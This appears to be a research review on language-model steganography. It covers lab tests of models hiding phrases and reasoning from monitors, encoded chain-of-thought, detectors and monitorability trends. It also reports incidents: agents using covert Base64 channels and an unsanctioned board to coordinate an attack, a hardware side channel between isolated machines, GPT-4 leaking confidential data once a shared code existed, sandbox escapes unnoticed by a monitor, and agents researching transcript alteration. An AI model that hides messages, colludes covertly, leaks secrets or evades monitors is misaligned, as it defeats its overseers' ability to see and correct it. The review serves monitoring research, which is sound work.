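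Peer review is more common in the older literature. Of the 36 generative hiding methods from 2025 and 2026, the survey lists 28 as published in a journal or at a conference and eight as preprints. Several of the schemes with security proofs appeared at the leading computer security conferences, where reviewers are used to checking such proofs. Twenty of the 60 detectors appeared in one journal, *IEEE Signal Processing Letters*, whose short papers leave little room for extensive testing.

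Most citations between the two literatures are from safety papers to the older work. Yan and colleagues set out to cover the era of large language models, but their survey cites none of the ten safety papers. Tailor and colleagues cite the older work at length, including the survey, and the LessWrong post *how dangerous is encoded reasoning* explains both classical definitions of security. A few people work in both fields, including Christian Schroeder de Witt, who helped develop the coupling scheme and co-authored four of the ten safety papers.

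A developer looking for countermeasures in the survey would find 60 ways of classifying a text, but nothing on rewriting as a defence or on examining a model's internal activity. The warden in the survey's account of detection can't edit messages, so the survey covers rewriting only as an attack that a hiding method should survive. Roger and Greenblatt tested rewriting as a defence.

### Definitions, benchmarks, replication and error rates

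Definitions are much more settled in the older literature, where researchers have shared Cachin's definition and that of Hopper and colleagues for more than twenty years. They measure security less consistently in practice. Yan and colleagues describe two quantities that papers report as KL divergence. The first compares the model's token probabilities with those that result from hiding the message. For the second, researchers use a separate program to turn whole texts into lists of numbers, assume that these numbers follow a bell curve, and compare the curves for clean texts and stegotexts. If people wrote the clean texts, a scheme can score exactly zero on the first measure and well above zero on the second.

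Even the term "perfect security" can mislead. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Xiang, Ou and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a method that leaves the cover text unchanged. The receiver extracts the message with a model that the sender has fine-tuned for that purpose. The text reveals nothing because the information is in the model, which the sender would need another secure way to deliver.

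AI safety researchers have not agreed on a definition of steganography. Anwar and colleagues argue that classical definitions do not work for a model's reasoning and propose the steganographic gap instead. Most experiments just count how often the receiver gets the message.

Neither research on hiding messages nor research on detecting them has a settled benchmark. Yan and colleagues find that papers on hiding differ in their prompts or datasets, their language models, the detectors they test against and their other measures. Detection papers share three collections of text, but not every paper uses all three. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, four of the nine detectors have no results for one of the two versions of the 2019 scheme.

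In safety research, *StegoBench*, which appeared on the ICML site in 2026, is a common test of whether fine-tuning can teach models to hide messages. It uses 18 schemes from the older literature, which makes it one of the few direct links between the two fields. Safety researchers have also begun to share materials. For example, Tailor and colleagues took their secret phrases and the wording of their main prompt from a 2025 study by Zolkowski and colleagues.

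Replication is weak in the older literature. The survey states that it repeats the results inventors reported, without rerunning any experiments. Researchers who introduce a new hiding method do rerun older ones, as Yan and Murawaki did, but they have an obvious interest in the new one doing better. Tailor and colleagues cite a more thorough check that is missing from the survey, a 2026 paper by Cao, Wang and Hu that detects statistical traces in software for theoretically secure schemes. Yaofei Wang, who co-wrote that paper, had helped devise two schemes with security proofs, Discop and SparSamp, so even this check did not come entirely from outsiders.

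Researchers have had less time to replicate the safety research, but other teams have started to test its results. Meier and colleagues showed that a tampered model could leak secrets. A year later, *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* reported that their encoding was easy to detect and tested a less obvious one. Tailor and colleagues released their code and the models' outputs, so others can at least check the analysis.

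Error rates are the least developed of the four. Studies of detectors usually report accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines the last two. Yan and colleagues note that these measures suit test sets with roughly equal numbers of clean texts and stegotexts. Real traffic is far from balanced, so the scores don't show how many alarms would be false. Yan and colleagues also call current security tests of hiding methods unrealistic, because they mostly compare stegotext with a model's ordinary output. Most papers don't use human readers, or even another model, to judge the texts.

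Researchers can measure a false positive rate on a model's own reasoning only when they planted the hidden code themselves, because otherwise they have no texts that they know are free of hidden messages.

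## Laboratory tests of whether models can hide messages themselves

In the usual laboratory test, researchers give a model an ordinary request and a secret phrase, and ask it to hide the phrase in its answer. A second copy of the model sees the answer but not the phrase, and tries to recover the phrase. The attempt succeeds if the recovered phrase matches the original.

### The first tests

Motwani and colleagues built the first suite of such tests in 2024 and ran it on six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They tested the skills needed for hidden communication separately. One is agreeing on a code without discussing it, which is easiest if one option stands out (a Schelling point, in game theory). Two copies of GPT-4 settled on the same simple code about 56% of the time, but on the same complex code only about 16% of the time. GPT-4 could also write and read Base64, a standard way of turning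 computer data into letters and digits, in 92% of attempts, and a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet, in 54%. It could not encrypt a message with a secret key unaided.

The undetectable schemes from the mathematical literature require much more of a model. To use the coupling method, a model would have to know its own token probabilities and compute a good coupling between them and the message. GPT-4 could sometimes write out plausible probabilities for toy sentences, but found minimum entropy couplings only in the smallest case, dimension two. In the full test, with another model overseeing the messages, GPT-4 got a hidden message through about 26% of the time. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring would probably contain the risk for now, but that GPT-4 had improved sharply on earlier models.

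The same researchers also staged a scenario to test whether a model would be willing to pass on secret information. GPT-4 held confidential investment information and had instructions not to share it. It refused to tell a user until the two had shared knowledge that could serve as a code and that the overseer apparently lacked. Then it passed the information on. A single scenario doesn't show how often a model would behave this way.

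Results improved in 2025. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* reports that commercial models reached up to 65% accuracy with 24-bit messages, the size of three letters in standard computer text. Open models trained for the task reached up to 60% with four-bit messages, which a random guess would get right one time in 16. In the same year, Zolkowski and colleagues tested some of the best models then available. According to Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, those models could pass hidden messages, but the best evidence of hidden reasoning was that they could track a two-valued state through a few changes.

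### Hiding a phrase under a given rule

In October 2026 Tailor and colleagues published a much more detailed study of the same kind of test. They used Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash. Each secret was a phrase of one to four words and at most 20 characters, such as "serene lakes". The sending model received an everyday request, the phrase and one of six encoding rules. The receiving model, another copy of the same model, got the request, the rule and the sender's answer.

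Four of the rules convert the phrase into other symbols, using Base64, hexadecimal (two symbols per character), binary (eight digits per character) or a fixed swap of one letter for another. The other two spell out the phrase with the first letters of successive sentences, or of every other sentence. Each model wrote 400 texts under each rule, 7,200 in all. The table shows the number of texts, out of 400, from which the receiving copy returned the right phrase.

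| Rule | Claude-Haiku-4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 345 | 330 | 341 |
| Hexadecimal | 290 | 324 | 343 |
| Binary | 20 | 52 | 331 |
| Letter swap | 152 | 286 | 350 |
| First letters of sentences | 316 | 243 | 395 |
| First letters of every other sentence | 288 | 35 | 380 |
| All six rules (out of 2,400) | 1,411 | 1,270 | 2,140 |

Overall, 67% of the attempts succeeded, and Gemini's success rate was 89%. These figures measure communication, not concealment. In 1,524 of the 3,600 texts under the Base64, hexadecimal and binary rules, the sender wrote out the full encoded phrase. In Base64, for example, "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=", which most readers would notice in a paragraph of travel advice even if they couldn't read it.

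Small models often did worse than that. Tailor and colleagues ran a separate test with six models, eight rules and 19,200 texts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, conveyed its message in 9.3% of attempts, but in most of these successes (6.8% of all attempts) the message was plainly visible in the text.

Longer messages are harder to hide, but how much harder depends on the model and the rule. In one version, the sender hid between two and five bits, each by choosing between two near-synonyms such as "likely" and "probably". GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 84% with two bits to 76% with five, while that of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, stayed at about 90%. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 23% to 4%, roughly what guessing would achieve. In another version, the sender had to place each keyword directly after a word of a given type, such as a noun or a verb. Qwen3-4B's success rate dropped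 from 46% with two keywords to 11% with four, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 91% to 81%. All of these messages are short, since five bits are barely enough to encode one letter of the alphabet.

Some texts failed because they were too short, which has little to do with codes. A text needs at least 19 sentences to spell a ten-letter phrase with every other sentence. GPT-5.4-mini wrote too few sentences for its phrase in 337 of 400 texts.

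### What a recovery score leaves out

Testing whether a receiver can recover a hidden message measures the sender and receiver together. To assess the sender separately, Tailor and colleagues wrote a program that takes the secret phrase and searches the text for it using a fixed list of patterns. The program contains no language model, so its result is the same every time and does not depend on the receiver's skill.

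It could reconstruct the phrase from 168 texts that the receiving model had failed to read. A recovery score counts these as failures, so someone looking only at the score might conclude that the sender couldn't hide anything. They might also blame the receiver for the sender's errors. In the larger test, GPT-5.4-mini broke the every-other-sentence rule in nearly all its texts. For 382 of these, the researchers compared the receiver's answer with the letters in the text. The two matched in 287 cases, which means the receiver had read the text correctly and the error was the sender's.

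One model can recover nearly all of a set of hidden messages while another recovers almost none. Tailor and colleagues took 158 texts in which odd and even word lengths spelled out a phrase in binary. Gemini had written 153 of them and GPT-5.4-mini the other five. They gave all the texts to three models. Gemini recovered the phrase from 157 of them, GPT-5.4-mini from 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 from one.

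The weaker readers mostly had trouble finding the symbols. All three models decoded a plain Base64 string almost every time. On a set of 72 texts with less obvious patterns, Claude recovered 5 phrases and GPT-5.4-mini recovered 16. When the researchers explained which pattern to look for and where, Claude recovered 57 and GPT-5.4-mini 30. When they supplied the correct symbols and asked only for the last step, Claude reconstructed 56 messages and GPT-5.4-mini all 72. But even with instructions, neither model extracted a fully correct string of digits from any of the 12 texts that used odd and even word lengths. A developer who tested a channel with one of these readers would badly underestimate how well it can carry hidden messages.

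The checking program can also miss messages, because it finds only the patterns on its list. At first the list contained the forms that each rule most obviously suggests. The program verified messages in 42.8% of Gemini's texts, the lowest share of the three models, against 49.4% for GPT-5.4-mini, even though Gemini's receiver had recovered by far the most phrases. After studying the texts, the researchers added six patterns based on word lengths or the first letters of words. The program then found the phrase in another 706 of the same texts, 675 of them from Gemini, which raised Gemini's share to 71.0%, the highest of the three.

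Searching enough texts with enough patterns will eventually produce a match by accident. As a control, Tailor and colleagues searched each of 1,500 texts for a phrase that belonged to a different text. The six added patterns produced no matches, so the true rate of accidental matches is probably below 0.2%, which would explain at most about 14 of the 706 finds. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation, but the control doesn't prove that the receiver used the same pattern as the program.

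Successful recoveries are also hard to interpret. For 946 of the 4,821 successes, the program found neither an encoded phrase nor the phrase in plain sight. Some of these texts may use patterns nobody has thought to look for. In others, the receiver may have pieced the phrase together from fragments, since it had been told that the answer was a short phrase and senders that broke the rule often got most of the encoding right. Under the two sentence rules, the receiver returned the correct phrase from 294 texts in which not all the letters were in the right place.

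The edited texts support this explanation. After a one-letter change to the hidden message, Gemini returned the old message in 44 of 58 cases. It read "meeia molds us" as "media molds us", but when "virtual care here" was changed to "virtual case here", where the new word makes sense, it correctly returned the new message. Spelling correction can't fully explain the results, because Gemini also returned "tolar is clean" exactly as written. When the edits changed the wording but kept the hidden message, Gemini returned that message for 59 of 60 texts.

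If recovery were scored against the original phrase, those 44 replies would count as successes, even though the text no longer contained that phrase. Tests of defences have the same weakness. If recovery drops after someone rewrites a text, the message may be gone, or a better reader may still be able to recover it.

### Codes that models devise

Tailor and colleagues told the models which rule to use, but the binary rule covers only how to turn a phrase into zeros and ones, not how to put those digits into a paragraph. Gemini often represented them with odd and even word lengths, or with words from the first and second halves of the alphabet. The researchers didn't tell the receiving copy of Gemini about either pattern, but it recovered nearly all the phrases. When they replaced the entire hidden phrase in nine texts that used odd and even word lengths, Gemini returned the new phrase every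 time.

This result goes well beyond the 56% agreement on simple codes that Motwani and colleagues found with GPT-4, although the tasks differ and the two copies of Gemini already shared most of the code. It also matters to a warden who can see the models' prompts. The warden could read an instruction to use a particular code, but a pattern that two copies choose independently need not appear in any prompt.

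Schulz and colleagues went further and asked models to design a whole scheme. The model described its scheme, then used it to hide a series of numbers in an ordinary answer. A fresh copy of the model was given the description and the answer and tried to read the numbers. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, with reinforcement learning, which makes good attempts more likely by rewarding them. Each text carried ten values, each a zero or a one, and within 140 training steps the fresh copy was reading 99% of them. By the end, a monitoring model found the answers almost entirely unremarkable. This shows that a model can invent a usable code when asked. It doesn't show that two copies would invent the same code, because the receiving copy was given the description.

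### Codes that nobody asked for

In the remaining kind of experiment, researchers train a model for another purpose and a code appears as a side effect. The main example is *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, where two small models learned to replace penalised strings in their reasoning, although no prompt mentioned codes or hiding.

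The researchers checked that the model's answers depended on the substitutes. In one task the model had to follow a coin through a series of flips, and it answered correctly 98% of the time. When they always began its reasoning with the substitute for the same side of the coin, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing. A neutral opening caused no drop. In a second task, about characters in stories, the training penalised certain names. The model also began to replace names it had not seen in training, so it had learned a general habit and not just a list of replacements.

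These results are fragile and come from simple settings. Only one of three training runs on the coin task found a working code in the six hours allowed. The "monitor" was a filter that searched for listed strings, which is much easier to evade than a person or a capable model. Schulz and colleagues object that the reasoning stayed legible and was not hidden inside innocent-looking text. They are right by the ordinary meaning of steganography, since a person reading the coin task could work out what the substitutes stood for. But the experiment still shows that penalising a model's words can remove the evidence a monitor relies on without changing the behaviour.

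Mathew and colleagues found in *Hidden in Plain Text* that training against a monitor can also produce hidden messages between models. Software tools can help models build more sophisticated hiding schemes. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) examines how attackers can train models to evade particular detectors.

### Hidden reasoning is harder than hidden messages

Passing on a hidden message only requires a model to encode information it already has, while reasoning in hidden form also requires it to read its earlier steps back from the text and use them to work out the next one. Schulz and colleagues directly compared these two abilities and a third, reasoning in gibberish that isn't disguised as ordinary text.

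One of their tasks is a shell game. A ball starts under one of five cups, and the model must say where it is after ten moves. In the hidden reasoning version, the model had to write about an unrelated topic and use the formatting of its words or sentences to record the ball's position after each move. The researchers switched off the models' normal reasoning mode so that the models had nowhere else to write out their reasoning. In the messaging version, the prompt supplied the positions.

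Schulz and colleagues tested eight models with instructions and worked examples, and several could pass messages accurately and discreetly. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 87% of the values right in text that the monitor rated 1.2 on a suspicion scale from 1 to 10, about the same as text with no code. The monitor didn't know the scheme, and one that did could have read the values itself. When the models hid their reasoning in other text, they recorded the ball's first few positions correctly but did no better than chance on the rest. None found the ball more often this way than when it answered immediately. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first few positions internally and then wrote them down. Reasoning in text that was openly gibberish did help one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

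Training narrowed the gap between messaging and hidden reasoning but didn't close it. With reinforcement learning on a simpler task, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned messaging in about 100 steps. After 760 steps, its accuracy on hidden reasoning was 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then trained six models on finished examples of correct encoding, which should be the easiest way to learn. The models learned messaging in 300 to 2,100 steps. They failed to learn hidden reasoning within the training budget in five of the eleven combinations of model and task, and in the other six it took 2.4 to 20 times as long as messaging.

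The exception was a visible task with many arbitrary choices. The model had to try many random ways of packing items into a bag, and could use some of those choices to record its hidden steps. With only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 followed a two-valued state through 24 changes and gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered without any working. The other eight models in this test, including Claude Sonnet 5, lost track of the state before the end. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mastered a nine-step version in about 20 training steps.

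A further run is more worrying because its reward was more realistic. The researchers rewarded the final answer but not the hidden steps, and deducted points for suspicious text. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned nothing in 40 training steps. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30, and its hidden record of the intermediate steps became accurate as well. The prompt had supplied the code, but the model learned to rely on it without any direct reward for doing so. Its text still looked fairly suspicious when the run ended.

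To check whether trained models used their hidden notes, Schulz and colleagues changed one recorded value and let the model continue. When the change came after the first three or four positions, no model returned to the correct sequence. Most continued from the wrong value, and the others lost track of the sequence. This is good evidence that the models used their notes, though a model may behave unusually when someone alters its text.

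Fuller instructions may explain an earlier result from Zolkowski and colleagues, who asked GPT-4.5 to track a changing position while hiding each step in its answer. Schulz and colleagues report that the model was right about 75.5% of the time with either of two codes and 72.1% without one, which the original study took as an early sign of hidden reasoning. GPT-4.5 is no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability. They noticed that the instructions for the codes also explained the tracking task more fully than the comparison prompt did. When they added that explanation to the comparison prompt, without mentioning a code, six of the seven models improved by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points.

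Against this fairer comparison, one code gave no advantage. The other still helped two models, by 3.7 and 5.3 points in a larger rerun. But when the researchers decoded those two models' answers, the hidden steps were right no more often than chance. The instruction to use the code had helped even though the coded text contained no useful information, possibly because it made the models work through the moves one at a time. A correct final answer, like a recovery score, therefore did not show what the text contained.

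Schulz and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what models would do in practice, because they asked for the behaviour and rewarded it generously. That argument is weaker for the newest models. The researchers applied their strongest training methods mostly to small and mid-sized models, and in the packing tests the more capable models succeeded where others failed. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026 with prompts alone. Sonnet 5 took part only in the packing test because Claude models often refused the other tasks. Tailor and colleagues used their suppliers' smaller, cheaper models.

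None of these studies tested the strongest public models available in December 2026, and GPT-5.5 is a generation behind OpenAI's best. Schulz and colleagues could not afford larger training runs on frontier models and asked the safety teams at the leading companies to run them.

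## What has been observed in systems in use

In nearly all of these experiments, the models hid messages because researchers had asked or trained them to. Since 2024, researchers and journalists have reported several cases of apparent hidden messages outside them. Some involve products customers were using, while others come from simulations or a company's own training and testing. For each case, it helps to ask whether there was a hidden message, whether anyone recovered it, who designed the code, and whether the message was in the text or elsewhere.

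### Odd words and shared slang

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues reported strange passages in the written reasoning of o3, an early OpenAI reasoning model released earlier that year. Words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" kept turning up where their usual meanings made little sense. Anyone reading the reasoning could see them, and Schoen and colleagues did not recover a second message from them. The words might be private shorthand, and so a kind of encoded reasoning, or they might be a habit left over from training that plays no part in the reasoning. The coin-flip experiment suggests testing this by changing the words and seeing whether the answers change too.

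Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, found a clearer case of models inventing vocabulary in the slang used by its agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser). The Guardian reported the finding on 15 September 2026, and SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a blog post, describes the set-up. Emergence ran eighty agents in eight simulated worlds for sixteen days. Seven worlds each used a single model, and the eighth used a mix of them. The agents had jobs, a currency and reputations to protect. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) quotes Emergence's executive chair, Satya Nitta, as saying that the agents had no instructions to invent a language.

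The agents invented many terms of their own. Claude agents wrote "name-first" when someone took personal responsibility for a claim. In the mixed world, "cold read", meaning a check by someone with no stake in the result, appeared 1,472 times. In the first days, human reviewers reportedly could not follow about 55% of the messages from Gemini agents, 50% from OpenAI agents, over 40% from Claude agents and 20% from DeepSeek agents. Messages from Qwen and Mistral agents remained mostly readable.

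Slang is not a message hidden inside another message. One Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". A "cold" reader is an independent one, so the phrase means that a document improved with each of three reviews, and there is no sign of any further meaning. SmarterArticles calls this compression rather than a cipher, which seems right. Steganography also depends on text looking normal, and this phrase looks strange.

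The percentages are hard to interpret. Emergence had not released the full transcripts when the story appeared, so nobody else could repeat the analysis. An outsider would probably also struggle with many messages between nurses or bond traders, so it is hard to say whether 55% is high without a human comparison. Wardens still have a practical problem, because a real code would not stand out if reviewers can't follow half of the agents' ordinary messages.

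Newspapers have exaggerated this kind of finding before. In 2017, two negotiating programs at Facebook began producing repetitive strings because their training did not reward grammatical English. The researchers changed the training to keep the output readable, but newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down an AI with a secret language.

### Messages in web addresses

In early September 2026, Reuters covered a report on thousands of AI agents that had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board, where they traded answers to a timed test. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged this one site. Volunteers then searched for the odd names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused, and traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Much of this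 remained unconfirmed, because the volunteers could read the posts but usually could not tell who was running the agents.

*URL Laundering by Rogue Agents*, by the security research group Zenity Labs, reports finding about 1,000 further messages. The agents had packed each message into a web address, and search tools that record links had picked up many of these addresses between 10 May and 20 July 2026. The messages were in Base64, the standard encoding that also appeared in the laboratory tests. Base64 has no key, so Zenity could decode them exactly.

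Most of the decoded messages contained links to public statistics that the agents needed for their tasks, each with a short label. Fewer contained the answers themselves, and a few dozen were only tests. Zenity thinks the agents were storing links and results for one another, not holding conversations. It attributes most of the messages to the agents in the Reuters story because the destinations, outside services and style of labelling match. The connection is less certain for about a third, which concern subjects the original report does not mention, such as the results of a South African cycle race.

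There may be many more. On 25 September, Oreskovic (2026) wrote in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* that OpenAI's agents had reportedly created nearly one million links with encoded information.

These messages were a covert channel, since OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate this way and apparently did not notice it at first. The agents chose the code themselves, but they used Base64, a standard one, and did not disguise the result as ordinary writing. A long Base64 string in a web address is easy to recognise, even though it is hard to read without decoding.

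Investigators had much better access to another incident, an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI. They found that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

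This was also a covert channel, and it was far more consequential than the web addresses. It helped the agents reach goals they could not have achieved alone. But the investigators could quote readable reasoning in which agents came across the board and joined in. The agents also did extensive research on altering their own transcripts, which is a concern for anyone who relies on transcripts as evidence, though it is a different threat from a hidden message.

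### Messages in hardware and invisible characters

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October 2026, describes tests in which agents exchanged information between separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers that can share one physical machine. OpenAI had used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in a new containment system. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, the agents had no network link or shared file and communicated through the hardware their machines had in common. They did so when asked, and security researchers had already demonstrated the same general kind of channel between cloud computers.

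The agents sent hidden information through a channel other than text. A warden could read every sentence they wrote and find no payload, although he might find them discussing the plan in their reasoning. Detectors for hidden messages in text would miss this channel, and so would network monitoring.

Some attacks hide a message in a text's invisible characters rather than in its wording. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every letter and symbol, includes characters that many programs do not display. A language model may still receive them, so an attacker can hide instructions to a commercial assistant in a document that looks harmless to the user. Attackers can also use these characters to get data out of an assistant. In August 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack in which Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, put a user's private data into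 a link as invisible characters. Microsoft changed the product so that the demonstration no longer worked.

These attacks use real hidden messages, and researchers have recovered some of them. But people designed the code, and the assistant only reads the hidden instructions or unwittingly sends the data. The visible words can be anything, and software can remove the invisible characters.

### Unwritten reasoning and encoded reasoning

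Several of these cases came to light because people could read what the agents had written. Developers also rely on readable text when they check a model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described this kind of checking as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Recent evidence suggests that it is fragile, but mostly for a reason that has little to do with codes.

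Suppose someone asks a model to multiply 17 by 24. With visible reasoning, the model writes 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. With unwritten reasoning, it does the calculation internally and writes only "408". With encoded reasoning, it might write two sentences about the weather whose wording records 340 and 68, then read those numbers back from its own text and add them.

A monitor that reads the text misses the reasoning in both the second and third cases, but a warden has different options in each. A warden can try to decode encoded steps or remove them by paraphrasing the text. If the steps were never written, neither method works, and the warden would have to examine the model's internal activity or infer the reasoning from what the model does. So a model that does well without useful written reasoning is not necessarily hiding reasoning in its text.

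The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, has measured how these abilities are changing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the team had anticipated.

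*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), reports that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result among the models tested earlier was about six minutes. Both times estimate the problems' difficulty, not how long the models took.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* supports this with a wider range of tasks. It roughly estimates that, without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. The true figure could be from eight minutes to an hour, because the model solved nearly everything in the test set. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict a figure of about seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

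A model that can do more reasoning steps internally has less need to write them down, whether in plain or encoded text. Better internal reasoning could make encoded reasoning less useful to a model without telling its overseers any more about how it reasons.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, distinguishes a model's ability to reason without writing from its control over what it writes. The ability to reason without writing improves as pretraining makes a model better at predicting text, and with some changes to the model's architecture. Control over what it writes can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models produced. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they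 become more capable.

Control over written reasoning is the ability closer to steganography, and the evidence on it has changed within a year. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, which it took as good news for monitoring. Larger models did somewhat better, but control declined with more post-training and longer reasoning. The November result that reinforcement learning can increase control is hard to reconcile with the decline under post-training, because reinforcement learning is a large part of post-training. Perhaps the effect depends on which behaviour the training rewards.

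AISI tested how well models can control their reasoning by telling them to leave certain content out of it. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, without being told to. Leaving content out also differs from hiding a message in the text, because the remaining text doesn't have to encode what was omitted.

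The institute also tested a monitor that sees a model's actions but not its reasoning. Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of all its runs in which Mythos refused, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of runs overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The test concerns hidden behaviour, not hidden messages, but it suggests that monitoring actions alone won't fully replace reading the reasoning.

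The developers report similar trends. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning.

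### Which cases are steganography in text

The cases fall on different sides of the two definitions.

| Case | Who devised the code | Where the information was | Covert channel? | Steganography in text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3's odd words | Unknown, if there was a code | In visible wording | Not shown | Not shown |
| Emergence's slang | The agents | In visible wording | Not shown | No |
| OpenAI agents' web addresses | The agents, using a standard encoding | In visible strings of symbols | Yes | No |
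| Separate virtual machines | The agents, at the testers' request | In shared hardware | Yes, as a test | No |
| Invisible characters | Human attackers | In characters that readers cannot see | Yes | Yes, but not in the wording |

None of these cases shows a deployed model hiding a message in fluent prose of its own accord. The invisible characters come closest to steganography, but people designed those attacks. The web addresses are the best example of agents setting up a channel by themselves, but they don't look like innocent text. They also come from agents that OpenAI was running internally. OpenAI notes in its October report that models in development may not have completed their safety training, so they may behave differently from released products.

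The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that models in use never hide messages. Suppose someone puts the chance that a particular model does so at 20%. Finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 2% if the available checks would detect hidden messages 90% of the time, but only to about 19% if they would detect them 5% of the time. Nobody has measured the detection rate for real traffic, and it could well be low for a good code in fluent prose. Every case in the table had some feature that made it easier to find, such as strange words, a recognisable encoding or characters that the right software can display.

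Outsiders have also seen only a small part of the relevant material. When Axios reported on the volunteers' search, OpenAI had acknowledged just one of the message sites. The volunteers found the others by following traces on public websites, and a code in a company's internal transcripts would have left no such traces.

The METR investigation is somewhat stronger evidence because its staff examined the transcripts of agents that had strong reasons to communicate. Those agents used an open message board and reasoned legibly about it. But they may have had no reason to disguise anything if they believed that nobody was reading the board. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has separately found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when they are told that a monitor is watching. This leaves the monitor less to read, whether or not the model knows a secret code.

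## Detecting and disrupting hidden messages from the text alone

A warden who has only the text can try to classify it as clean or suspicious. He can also rewrite it to destroy any hidden message, even one he hasn't detected. Researchers have mostly studied classification. Their detectors often score above 90% in the laboratory, but they do much worse on unfamiliar text, and most of their alarms would be false if hidden messages are rare. Rewriting can stop more messages, but it also alters texts that contain no hidden message.

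### How a text detector works

To build a detector, developers collect clean texts and stegotexts, usually in equal numbers. They describe each text with a set of numbers, called features, and train a classifier to tell the two collections apart. The trained classifier then scores each new text. Yan and colleagues define a detector as this score and a threshold, with every text whose score reaches the threshold being flagged.

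One common feature is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were as hard to predict, on average, as if each had been picked at random from 50 equally likely options.

Perplexity works better against some hiding methods than others. In *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, sentences from film reviews had an average perplexity of 254. Stegotexts in the same style averaged 119 when the hiding program used Huffman coding, which gives shorter labels to more probable words, and 262 when it used arithmetic coding. A detector can catch many of the Huffman texts by looking for sentences that are too predictable, but perplexity is little help against arithmetic coding. Seven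 older neural detectors in the same study also did better against Huffman coding, with accuracy of about 77% to 82%, compared with 68% to 74% for arithmetic coding.

Developers can also let a neural network find the features. The network converts each text into a list of several hundred numbers, called a representation, and training adjusts the conversion to separate the two collections as well as possible. This can pick up patterns nobody thought to measure, but it is hard to know which difference between the collections the detector relies on.

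Lowering a detector's threshold can catch more stegotexts, but it can also flag more clean texts. Suppose a detector gives two clean texts scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and two stegotexts scores of 0.5 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.7, it catches one stegotext and flags neither clean text. With a threshold of 0.4, it catches both stegotexts but also flags one of the two clean texts, so its false positive rate is 50%.

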